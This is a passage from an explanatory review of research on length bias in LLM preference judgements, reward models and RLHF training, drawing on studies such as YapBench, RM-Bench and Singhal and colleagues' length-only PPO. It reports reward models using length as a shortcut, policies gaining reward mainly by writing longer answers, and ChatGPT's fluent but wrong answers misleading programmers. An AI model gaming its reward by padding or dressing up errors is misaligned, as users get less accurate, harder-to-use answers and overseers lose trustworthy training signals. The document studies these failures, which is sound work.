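The team also predicted the choices from different sets of features. Accuracy and harmlessness gave a pseudo-R² of 0.551, where a higher value means better prediction. Length, clarity and completeness together gave 0.588, and all the features combined gave 0.731. The two groups' separate values add up to 1.139, well above the combined value, so the groups overlap a great deal. A more complete medical answer can also be a safer one, though the researchers call the second group "surface" features. Because they tested length together with clarity and completeness, the result doesn't show how much length contributed on its own.

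Long responses failed on harmlessness 50% of the time, compared with 23% for short ones. This doesn't show that length caused the failures, because harder cases may call for longer responses. Responses to long case descriptions also failed more often than responses to short ones, at 37% compared with 22%. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the model rankings, where no model failed on harmlessness more than 18% of the time.

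### Programmers who could test the answers

In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave readers a way to check the answers they read. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its answers with the human answers the askers had accepted.

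ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, while the human answers averaged 214. The researchers found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% to be verbose, with redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. The share judged verbose was 87% for how-to questions and 60% for debugging questions.

Twelve programmers, mostly students, then compared pairs of answers to a sample of eight questions. They could search the web and run code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated it higher for correctness, conciseness and usefulness, but rated both about the same for comprehensiveness. The human answers were also shorter on average, but their greater accuracy probably explains the preference.

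The programmers still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 attributed this to ChatGPT's comprehensive, readable and logical-sounding explanations. Steyvers and colleagues later suggested something similar about length and trust. But the programmers were describing several qualities at once, and polished prose can persuade without being long.

Kabir and colleagues also found that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were incorrect. The figure is high partly because the researchers chose five questions that ChatGPT got wrong and three that it got right. If participants had ignored correctness and seen every question equally often, about 63% of the answers they preferred would have been wrong. With 56 pairs in total, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. The answers also came from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so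 its error rate is a poor guide to current models.

### Requests that need only a short answer

For some requests, a longer answer adds little that is useful. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduced YapBench, a set of 304 such requests, and tested 76 models available by the end of 2025. The requests fall into three groups: unclear messages such as "fix this", where the best reply is a brief question; factual questions with a one-word or very short answer; and coding tasks that need a single line.

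For each request, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. They then counted the characters a model wrote beyond it:

excess = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

The YapIndex is the average of a model's median excess in the three groups. GPT-5.2, for example, had medians of 190, 49.5 and 21 characters, which average 86.8.

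| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 196.5 | 45.5 | 27.5 | 89.8 |

All five are among the ten least wordy models overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, so more capable models don't necessarily keep simple answers shorter. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered only "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added facts about the planet's size. Newer models tended to be wordier, but release date accounted for only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21).

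The differences between columns are more informative than the overall ranking. Grok 4 Fast adds almost nothing to a line of code but more than 150 characters to a typical factual answer. A general tendency to write long answers would not produce that pattern, so training or product decisions seem to have made models add more length to some kinds of answers than others. The benchmark can't show how much of this came from preference training.

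*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* found a similar excess in mostly older models. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text in the responses it examined, and in about 19% of responses the user had to read past other text to reach it. On questions taken from Google searches, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 63 tokens and GPT-4o mini's averaged 142, while the reference answers averaged 27.

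Neither study asked users whether they minded the length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites other research in which people often preferred short answers for simple tasks, but its own scores measure how far answers exceed a minimum length that its researchers set.

Developers and users can also change how much a model writes. Some models have verbosity controls that let developers set a length without retraining. YapBench sends each request without a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, so a finished product's answers may be longer or shorter than the scores suggest. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, an instruction to give only the minimal answer shortened responses by up to 88%. It also raised the quality score, but that score measures overlap with short reference answers and so partly rewards brevity.

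### Wanting shorter answers and voting for longer ones

Users who ask a chatbot to be brief and voters who choose longer answers can be different people, since Caoui estimated that about a quarter of Arena's users lean towards the shorter answer. They may also be asking for different things. A vote on answers to a request for advice is little evidence of how much text someone wants when they ask a factual question, such as the name of a planet.

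The same person can also want different lengths in different situations. A voter comparing two answers may skim both and pick the one that seems to cover more, without needing to use either. Someone relying on a chatbot all day has to find what they need in every reply, and the reading time adds up. This difference can't fully explain why voters prefer longer answers, because Scale AI's users voted during their own conversations and still leaned towards them.

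Readers can complain about long answers even if their earlier votes for longer ones reflected what they wanted. Suppose a reader finds answers of about 300 words ideal and likes them less the further they are from that length. She picks the longer answer when comparing 100 words with 200, or 150 with 250. A developer trains a model on her choices, and it learns to write 600 words. She now wants shorter answers, although every vote she cast was accurate. The mistake was to assume that her preference for longer answers between 100 and 250 words would still hold at 600.

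Her complaint shows that the trained model writes more than she wants. To find out whether her votes were also biased, researchers would need to compare them with what she does when using the model, for the same kinds of request and range of lengths. If she kept voting for 400-word answers but set her own chatbot to write 200 words and got her work done just as well, her votes would overstate how much length helps her.

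## Reward models and raters compared on length

If reward models value length more than people do, comparing the two on the same pairs of answers should reveal it.

### One answer at two lengths

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this comparison for five features that reward models might overvalue: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer each one. They then built a counterfactual pair in two steps:

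1. GPT-4o rewrote its answer to be longer, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. GPT-4o rewrote that longer version to be shorter, with the same instruction.

People and models compared the two rewrites and were not given the original. GPT-4o may change a text's tone or wording as well as its length when rewriting it, but these changes should appear in both rewrites and cancel out.

Three crowdworkers from the United States or Britain judged each pair. They could call a tie, they had to justify their choice in writing, and the majority decided. After the team removed ties and three-way splits, 89 pairs remained. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, scored the same answers. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between the answers in each pair.

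The experiment fills a gap in the earlier rater studies, where people saw padded or repetitive text but did not say which version they preferred.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model scores the altered version higher, which for length means the longer one. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

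Suppose a reward model prefers the longer version in six pairs out of ten, a skew of 60%, and people prefer it in four, a skew of 40%. If people's four pairs are all among the model's six, the model and people disagree on two pairs, and miscalibration is 20%. If none of the four are among the six, they disagree on all ten, and miscalibration is 100%.

In the experiment, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs. A majority of the human raters preferred it in 33.7% of pairs (30 of 89). The 26-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 40 points, assuming the two rates are independent.

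The paper plots the miscalibration rate for length without printing the number, but about 42% fits both the paper's margin of error for a later change in this rate and its 39.4% average over all five features. Combined with the skews, a rate of 42% means that the reward models chose the longer version against the human majority in about 34% of pairs and the shorter version against the majority in about 8%, a ratio of about four to one.

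In this comparison, the extra text was supposed to add nothing, and people chose the shorter version two times out of three. In the experiments by Wu and Aji and by Yang and colleagues, people usually preferred the longer answer, but that answer could also contain more content. The results are more consistent with raters wanting more content than with raters rewarding length itself.

### What the reward models could have learned from their labels

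A reward model might favour length because the people who labelled its training data did. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked this in a sample of 2,500 of the Skywork pairs, whose labels they treat as human preferences. They report a correlation of −0.09 between extra length and human preference, and the figure was much the same for the training labels as for the new judgements. For the reward models' own choices on the rewritten pairs, the correlation was 0.67. (The −0.12 and +0.36 in the paper's abstract are averages over all five features.)

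If the labels barely favoured either length, the reward models did not simply copy a preference for long answers from them. This is the paper's best evidence that the models learned a shortcut. But the correlation across a whole dataset can be near zero even when raters prefer longer answers to some kinds of question and shorter answers to others, and a model could learn the preference for longer answers more readily.

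The correlations are also hard to reconcile with the skews. If every pair had the same difference in length, and the longer answer came first half the time, the skews would correspond to correlations of −0.33 for people and 0.20 for the reward models. The size of the difference must also have affected the choices, so the reward models may have favoured the longer answer mainly when it was much longer.

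Skew records which version scored higher but not by how much, so a reward model can have a more extreme skew than people without having learned anything wrong. Suppose 55 people out of 100 would choose the longer version in every pair. An accurate reward model would score the longer version slightly higher each time, and its skew would be 100%. This probably doesn't explain the difference here, because people leaned towards the shorter version and the reward models towards the longer one. An accurate model of these raters would normally have had a skew below 33.7%.

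### Doubts about the comparison

The crowdworkers hardly agreed. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a pair as 1 if all three raters made the same choice and as two thirds if they split two to one. The average for length was 71.9%, so the raters were unanimous on only about 14 of the 89 pairs. Three people tossing coins would average 75%. The option of calling a tie lowers the score a little, but most pairs had no obvious winner.

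The overall preference for the shorter version is still stronger than chance would explain, since coin tosses would produce a split as uneven as 30 to 59 less than 1% of the time. The disagreement is a bigger problem for the 42% miscalibration rate, because three other raters might often have reached a different majority. Some of that 42% therefore reflects noise in the human judgements rather than errors by the reward models.

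The rewrites may not have isolated length either. In the paper's sample pair, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise in ten words. The long answer, at 41 words, adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, and it calls stronger muscles "muscular fortification". People may have disliked its stiffer prose, while the reward models may have scored it higher for the extra information. Rewriting twice does not solve this problem if lengthening an answer adds jargon and shortening it removes it.

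The results for jargon suggest that wording could account for part of the gap. When GPT-4o was used to add technical terms, people chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time and the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. That difference of about 27 points is almost the same as the one for length.

These crowdworkers compared two versions of the same answer and had to explain their choice, which may have made padding easier to notice. Arena voters compare two different answers and don't have to explain their choice. The reward models might look less biased when compared with raters who worked like Arena voters.

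### Retraining on padded answers

To reduce the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on 1,000 new pairs. For each one, they kept the preferred answer from an existing pair and had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected one. The lengthened answer was still labeled as rejected, so the training penalized the reward models for favoring length.

| | Before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
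|---|---|---|---|
| Skew towards the longer version | 60.1% | 44.9% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) |
| Miscalibration | about 42% | about 39% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |

The reward models chose the longer version less often, though still more often than people did. They did not clearly get better at predicting which version people would prefer in a given pair. On the estimates above, they wrongly chose the longer version in about 25% of pairs, down from about 34%, but wrongly chose the shorter one in about 14%, up from about 8%. Their general preference for longer text had weakened, with little sign that they could distinguish useful text from padding. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

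### Correct answers that run long

A test does not need raters if one answer is right and the other is wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded each correct solution, to an average of 477 words, without changing the final answer.

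A reward model that rewards correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often at either length. None of the five reward models did. The last column of the table shows how their scores correlated with length in a separate test that used open-ended AlpacaEval questions and compared 64 answers to each.

| Reward model | Prefers the correct solution when it is short | Prefers it when it is long | Change in points | Correlation of score with length, open-ended questions |
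|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.17 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.13 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.09 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.07 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −0.06 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when the two were about equally long. It did well when the correct solution was much longer, so its choices must have depended on length or the detail that came with it. It would probably have chosen wrongly if the incorrect solution had been the much longer one.

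The four newer models did the opposite. Expanding the correct solution made them more likely to prefer a wrong answer, and for the Allen AI model this happened on a quarter of the problems. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers.

Bad expansions could also explain some of the drop. A fairly small language model had to nearly triple the length of each solution, and it may have added confused or mistaken steps that a good reward model should mark down. Even without such steps, some penalty for padding is reasonable, since the crowdworkers in the previous experiment penalised it too, but it shouldn't outweigh the correctness of the answer. No people judged these solutions, so it is unknown how often they would have let padding outweigh correctness.

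The final column shows that newer reward models don't always give longer answers lower scores. On open-ended questions, all three Skywork V2 models scored longer answers slightly higher. The same model can therefore penalise a long-winded calculation and mildly favour a longer piece of advice. These correlations come from ordinary answers whose content differs, so the scores may reflect quality rather than length. The same is true of the reward–length correlations that Singhal and colleagues report for earlier reward models.

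These correlations compare answers to the same question. When Fein and colleagues pooled answers to different questions from another benchmark, the four newer models' correlations were higher, ranging from 0.27 to 0.47. Some questions need longer answers, and a policy can't increase its reward by answering a different question, so the smaller, same-question correlations are the relevant ones for predicting what a policy will learn.

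### Wrong answers with more detail

In the mathematics test, the long answer was always correct. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also tested the more dangerous case, in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. Its opening example is a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks.

One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores predict that about 54% of raters would prefer the longer wrong answer to the correct one.

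For the full benchmark, GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect answers. (An uncensored model supplied the harmful ones in the safety category.) Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Liu and colleagues define hard accuracy as the share of pairs in which a reward model prefers the correct answer although the wrong one has the richer style. It averages three combinations:

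- concise and correct against detailed and wrong
- concise and correct against formatted and wrong
- detailed and correct against formatted and wrong

A leading reward model of the time, from the first Skywork series, scored 46.6% on hard accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. Length only partly explains this score, because the third combination mainly tests formatting.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, later ran five public reward models on the same hard pairs and reported the results by category. Setting their average accuracy beside the lengths of the answers gives a mixed picture:

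| Category | Concise correct answer (tokens) | Detailed wrong answer (tokens) | Formatted wrong answer (tokens) | Average hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 406 | 489 | 26% |
| Code | 503 | 623 | 658 | 32% |
| Mathematics | 319 | 504 | 720 | 41% |
| Safety | 25 | 183 | 438 | 85% |

Differences in length alone don't explain the reward models' accuracy. Accuracy is low on chat, where the wrong answer is at least ten times as long as the concise correct one. But the safety answers also differ enormously in length, and the reward models were still right 85% of the time. The safety pairs usually contrast a refusal with compliance, which is easy to detect. A wrong fact in a chat answer is harder to detect, and if a reward model fails to detect it, the score can depend on little except style and the extra information in the longer text.

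People miss errors too. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the ratings imply these chances of preferring a 50-word correct answer to a 100-word answer with errors:

| Errors in the longer answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 35% | 35% |
| Several minor factual errors | 41% | 51% |
| Several major factual errors | 42% | 69% |

An accuracy below 50% on such pairs therefore doesn't prove that a reward model favors length more than people do. The five reward models averaged 26% on chat, lower than any of the human figures, but the people judged different pairs. In two of the three combinations behind that average, the wrong answer was at least ten times as long as the correct one, compared with twice as long in Wu and Aji's experiment. In the third, it was about 1.4 times as long but also had formatting that the correct answer lacked. RM-Bench's annotators checked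 whether the chat answers were correct and did not say which they preferred, so the benchmark can't be used for a better comparison.

### Pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer

Arena-StyleConflict, a test set that comes with *BiasReducer*, uses human preferences between answers that were not rewritten. Liu, Miao and colleagues searched 140,000 Arena votes for English, single-question conversations without code in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. They kept those in which the voter chose the shorter answer, and sampled 1,000 of them.

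The five reward models agreed with the voter in 32.8% of pairs on average, so they usually preferred the longer answer that the voter had rejected. Agreement ranged from 20.3% for a Mistral-based model to 50.7% for InternLM2. A small model from the Skywork V2 series scored only 22.9% despite its newer training data. Editing the models' final scoring layer raised average agreement to 50.8%.

The way the team selected the pairs could produce numbers this bad even if the reward models took no shortcut. Suppose that for every pair of this kind, 60 out of 100 voters would choose the longer answer. Arena usually records one vote per pair, and the test set keeps only the pairs whose vote came from one of the other 40. A reward model that had learned the voters' tastes perfectly would score the longer answer higher every time, so its accuracy on the test set would be zero.

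Arena-StyleConflict shows that these reward models often fail to recognise when voters rejected a longer, more formatted answer. It can't show that the models prefer length more than voters do on average. To tell whether the models use length as a shortcut or have accurately learned voters' preferences, the researchers would also need the pairs in which voters chose the longer answer. They could then compare how often voters and reward models prefer the longer answer across both sets.

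### How large the shortcut is

There is reasonably good evidence that reward models trained on the first Skywork data use length as a shortcut. They tended to prefer the longer versions of answers, while people tended to prefer the shorter ones, and the models' training labels showed almost no overall preference for length. The best estimate of the difference between the models and people is 26 points, but some of that probably comes from stiff wording, and the estimate is based on 89 pairs on which the raters rarely agreed.

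No comparable estimate exists for newer reward models. Those tested by Fein and colleagues penalised long mathematical solutions, and on open-ended questions length explained less than 2% of the variation in their scores for answers to the same question. No one has shown that newer models generally favour length more than people want, although the small Skywork V2 model's result on Arena-StyleConflict is a reason to check. All of these reward models are public, and the companies behind the leading chatbots may use models that behave differently.

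Even an exact skew would not be enough to predict how much longer a policy's answers would become, because training depends on the size of the reward, while skew measures only how often the longer answer scores higher. Suppose lengthening an answer raises its score by 0.1 in 60% of cases and lowers it by 1 in the other 40%. The skew is 60%, as in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, but lengthening lowers the score by 0.34 on average. Training on those scores would not push a policy to write longer answers across the board, though the policy could still learn to lengthen the answers that score higher when longer.

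## Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues trained policies to see how training for a higher score changes a policy, which scores on fixed pairs of answers don't show. They rewarded some policies only for reaching a target length. According to AI judges, these length-only policies improved on the SFT model about as much as policies trained with ordinary RLHF did.

### Three datasets, one with rater labels

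The team used three sets of preference pairs:

| Dataset | Content | Pairs | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Answers to open-ended questions | 19,600 | Human raters |
| Stack | Technical answers from the StackExchange websites | 100,000 | Which answer had more upvotes |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | 40,000 | Which prompt produced the answer |

For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The other answer counts as preferred, although nobody compared the two. Only WebGPT's labels come from people who compared model answers, so only WebGPT can help distinguish bias in the raters from a shortcut learned by the reward model.

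Every policy was a version of Llama with 7 billion parameters. The researchers compared policies on 500 test questions per dataset, using *AlpacaFarm*'s panel of 12 simulated annotators, which run on three OpenAI models. Ordinary PPO beat the SFT model in 58% of comparisons on both WebGPT and Stack, and in 63% on RLCD.

### Rewards at equal length

The reward models scored longer answers higher, so PPO could have raised the average score just by making answers longer. To see what else it had learned, the team sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the two models' scores within each bucket:

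non-length gain = sum over buckets of (share of answers in the bucket) × (average PPO score − average SFT score)

Suppose the SFT model writes 80 short answers that score 0 and 20 long ones that score 1, for an average of 0.2. The PPO policy writes 20 short answers that score 0.1 and 80 long ones that score 1.1, for an average of 0.9. The average rises by 0.7, but the score within each length bucket rises by only 0.1, so the non-length gain is 14% of the total.

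| Dataset | Average length, SFT to PPO (tokens) | Total gain in score | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of PPO's gain in score came from anything other than longer answers. That estimate rests on few comparisons, because hardly any answers were as short after PPO as before it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average answer to 120 tokens. Length still accounted for 85% of the gain.

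Stack looks different partly because its answers could not get much longer. The team capped test answers at 256 tokens, and the average after PPO was 257 (presumably counting one extra token), so nearly every answer must have reached the cap.

The bucket method can't separate padding from content. A reward model that counted correct facts would also score longer answers higher, because stating more facts takes more words, and the method would count that gain as an effect of length.

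### A reward for length and nothing else

For the length-only baseline, Singhal's team replaced the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − |length of y / L − 1|

L is a target length in tokens. The researchers set it to 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack, values they found allowed answers to grow without becoming too long. With L = 156, the rewards are:

| Length of answer (tokens) | Reward |
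|---|---|
| 78 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 118 | 0.76 |
| 156 | 1.00 |
| 234 | 0.50 |

The reward falls when an answer exceeds the target length, but the WebGPT policy never got that far in training because the team capped answers at 156 tokens. Longer answers from this policy therefore always received a higher reward, though the usual KL penalty still applied.

The team tried the same reward without the KL penalty, and a method with no training that sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's average answer length in tokens and its win rate against the SFT model.

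| Method | WebGPT: length | WebGPT: win rate | Stack: length | Stack: win rate | RLCD: length | RLCD: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 58% | 257 | 58% | 94 | 63% |
| Length-only PPO | 118 | 56% | 252 | 59% | 98 | 64% |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 167 | 53% | 248 | 58% | 163 | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 | 48% | 249 | 57% | 117 | 52% |

With 500 questions, each win rate has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so length-only PPO and ordinary PPO are indistinguishable on all three datasets, even though ordinary PPO used reward models trained on thousands of labels and length-only PPO used a formula that ignores the meaning of the text.

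The first version of the paper, from October 2023, also set the two kinds of policy directly against each other. Singhal and colleagues left those results out of the final version:

| Win rate against ordinary PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Length-only PPO | 48% | 43% | 48% |

Length-only training closed most of the gap on WebGPT and RLCD but almost none of it on Stack, even though the length-only and ordinary policies had beaten the SFT model equally often there. The two policies' answers on Stack were about equally long, so the judges must have preferred something else about the ordinary policy's answers. This fits the bucket analysis, in which more than half of the gain on Stack came from features other than length. The claim that length reproduces most of RLHF's improvement holds for two of the three datasets.

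### Why the longest sample lost

Length-only PPO won 56% of comparisons with the SFT model on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. The longest of eight samples won only 48% and 52%, even though it was about 20 tokens longer than the PPO output on both datasets. The judges were therefore not simply rewarding length, and training on length must have changed something else about the answers.

Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty is responsible. A policy can earn the length reward by repeating itself, but repetitive text is improbable under the SFT model and incurs a large penalty. The policy may therefore write more with the smallest penalty by adding description, as the SFT model does in its better long answers. The results without the penalty fit this explanation. Those answers were much longer on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of the time.

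The two methods also produce long answers in different ways. The longest of eight samples is an outlier and may be long because it rambles, whereas training lengthens the typical answer. PPO may also make the policy's writing more consistent whatever the reward is. A run with a random reward would test that, but the team doesn't report one.

Either way, the result makes it harder to tell whether longer answers come from a preference for useful content or a preference for length. The length-only reward contained no information about what raters wanted. If the answers still became more informative, an incentive to write more can produce useful content as a by-product, and finding such content in a policy's longer answers doesn't prove that raters or a reward model favored it.

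### Half the length for nearly the same result

The researchers changed one step of training at a time to see where the extra length came from. The length-only policy for WebGPT wrote answers about half as long as the ordinary policy's, and the judges found them almost as good. The same was true of several other policies in the study.

| WebGPT policy | Average length (tokens) | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
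|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 | 42% |
| Length-only PPO | 118 | 48% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 45% |
| Overlong answers left out of training | 127 | 48% |
| Rewards rescaled | 128 | 49% |
| Reward model trained with mismatched answers added | 139 | 49% |
| Reward model trained only on low-confidence pairs | 141 | 44% |

Rescaling means subtracting the average of recent rewards from each reward, then dividing by their typical spread. The mismatched answers come from other questions, and the reward model learned to score them below an on-topic answer.

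Four of these policies came within two points of ordinary PPO with answers about 90 to 110 tokens shorter. By the judges' standards, the first 20 to 40 extra tokens came with a real improvement, and the next 90 or so added little. The judges' preference for length should have helped PPO's longer answers, so the near-ties are stronger evidence that the extra length added little. But the two policies that did clearly worse wrote answers no shorter than the others, so a moderate length didn't guarantee a good result.

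The results were worse on the other datasets. On RLCD, the policy lost between 6 and 9 points against ordinary PPO with almost every change. A direct penalty on long answers stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack.

After the changes to PPO, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and length accounted for a similar share of the gain in score. The researchers concluded that PPO was not the main cause and examined the reward models next.

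### What the reward models had learned

For each prompt, the team sampled eight answers and correlated their scores with their lengths.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label favours the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model agrees with the label | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement after balancing the data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
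| Correlation after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but among answers to the same question, length explains about half of the variation in the reward model's scores (the correlation is 0.72, and 0.72 squared is 0.52). As with skew, a reward model that has accurately learned a slight preference for length can still score the longer answer higher in every pair, so this contrast doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut.

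The high correlation shows that the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. Raters had other reasons for their choices, since they agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reward model matched the labels 61.5% of the time, 11.5 points better than guessing, and always choosing the longer answer would achieve half of that gain. A policy trained on such a reward has few ways to improve its score other than writing longer answers.

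PPO raised the average WebGPT score by 0.82, nearly all of it through length. For a gap of that size, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 69% of raters would prefer the PPO answer, but the AI judges preferred it 58% of the time. This rough comparison is consistent with a reward model that overvalues length, although the judges may differ from WebGPT's raters, and training against any imperfect reward tends to produce scores that are too high.

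### Balancing the labels

If the reward models favored longer answers only because the labels did, balancing the labels should remove the bias. The team grouped the pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often in every group.

On WebGPT, balancing the data removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the researchers didn't train a policy with it. Discarding data may have contributed to the drop, but a 55.7% preference for longer answers can be balanced by removing as little as 11% of the pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a later experiment in which balancing also weakened the link between reward and length but lowered accuracy.

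Stack's reward model still had a useful accuracy of 61.9%, and the policy trained on it averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. This policy beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. It is the study's best example of RLHF improving answers while shortening them, but the ordinary PPO policy was easy to beat. The cap must have cut off most of its answers, and judges may have preferred complete ones.

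On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although the balanced labels no longer favoured longer answers. This would fit the shortcut explanation well if the reward model were relying on length itself. However, RLCD's preferred answers were generated with a prompt that asked for better answers, so they may contain more detail than rejected answers of the same length. A reward model that learned to score detailed answers higher would still score most long answers higher.

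### Confident mistakes

The researchers also followed each training pair over five passes through the data, recording the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's. This difference is positive when the reward model ranks the pair as the label does, and further from zero when the model is more confident. It stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward models learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the models got confidently right, and overwhelmingly the shorter one in pairs they got confidently wrong.

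Singhal and colleagues infer that the reward models failed to learn from most of the data and relied on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer won. The pattern shows that length, or something closely related to it, drove the confident predictions. It doesn't show that the models were too confident, because, as with Arena-StyleConflict, even an accurate reward model will be wrong when a rater goes against the usual preference. When a model scores one answer a point higher than another, raters should prefer that answer about 73% of the time. A much lower rate would show that the model gave length too much weight, but the paper doesn't report the rate.

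### Other goals and methods

One experiment in the paper's appendix is strong evidence that PPO alone doesn't make answers longer. The team trained a reward model on Anthropic's labels for harmlessness rather than helpfulness. The model's scores had a correlation with length of about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is often harmless. PPO didn't lengthen answers with this reward model, though it did when the reward favoured length.

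DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD. All three increases are smaller than PPO's. A policy trained without a separate reward model can still learn a shortcut, because it has to learn from the labels which answers are better.

The team also trained reward models with 13 billion parameters to see whether larger ones would do better. Accuracy improved only slightly, from 80% to 81.2% in one case. But the researchers didn't report how strongly these models' scores correlated with length, and they didn't train policies with them, so it remains largely unclear whether larger reward models would also lead to longer answers.

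### No people judged the results

The most quoted result, that a length reward matches RLHF, depends entirely on AI judges. Singhal's team acknowledges that these judges may favour length and says it therefore gave more weight to other measures. The longest-of-eight test shows that the judges don't prefer just any longer answer, but they may still favour text that looks detailed, whether or not the details are right.

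One of the paper's sample questions was which mixture a magnet would separate. The SFT model chose paper and plastic cups, while the PPO policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other options were wrong. Another question was how to detect an unplugged power cord in Symbian, an old phone operating system. The SFT model listed three links. The PPO policy named a function to call but went on to discuss Android, a different system. Both PPO answers are longer and look more helpful, but a programmer would probably reject the Symbian one.

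Judging errors could have skewed the comparison in either direction. If people value length less than the judges do, the ordinary WebGPT policy, with its 230-token answers, may have been worse than the length-only one. If people notice mistakes that the judges miss, the learned reward may have improved answers in ways the win rates don't show.

### Later tests with people and newer models

No one seems to have repeated length-only PPO with human raters. The nearest test with people used supervised fine-tuning. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in the Alpaca instruction dataset. They compared it with the same model fine-tuned on all 52,000 examples. People preferred the model trained on the longest answers in 71.0% of 425 judgements, although the researchers had told them not to consider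 length.

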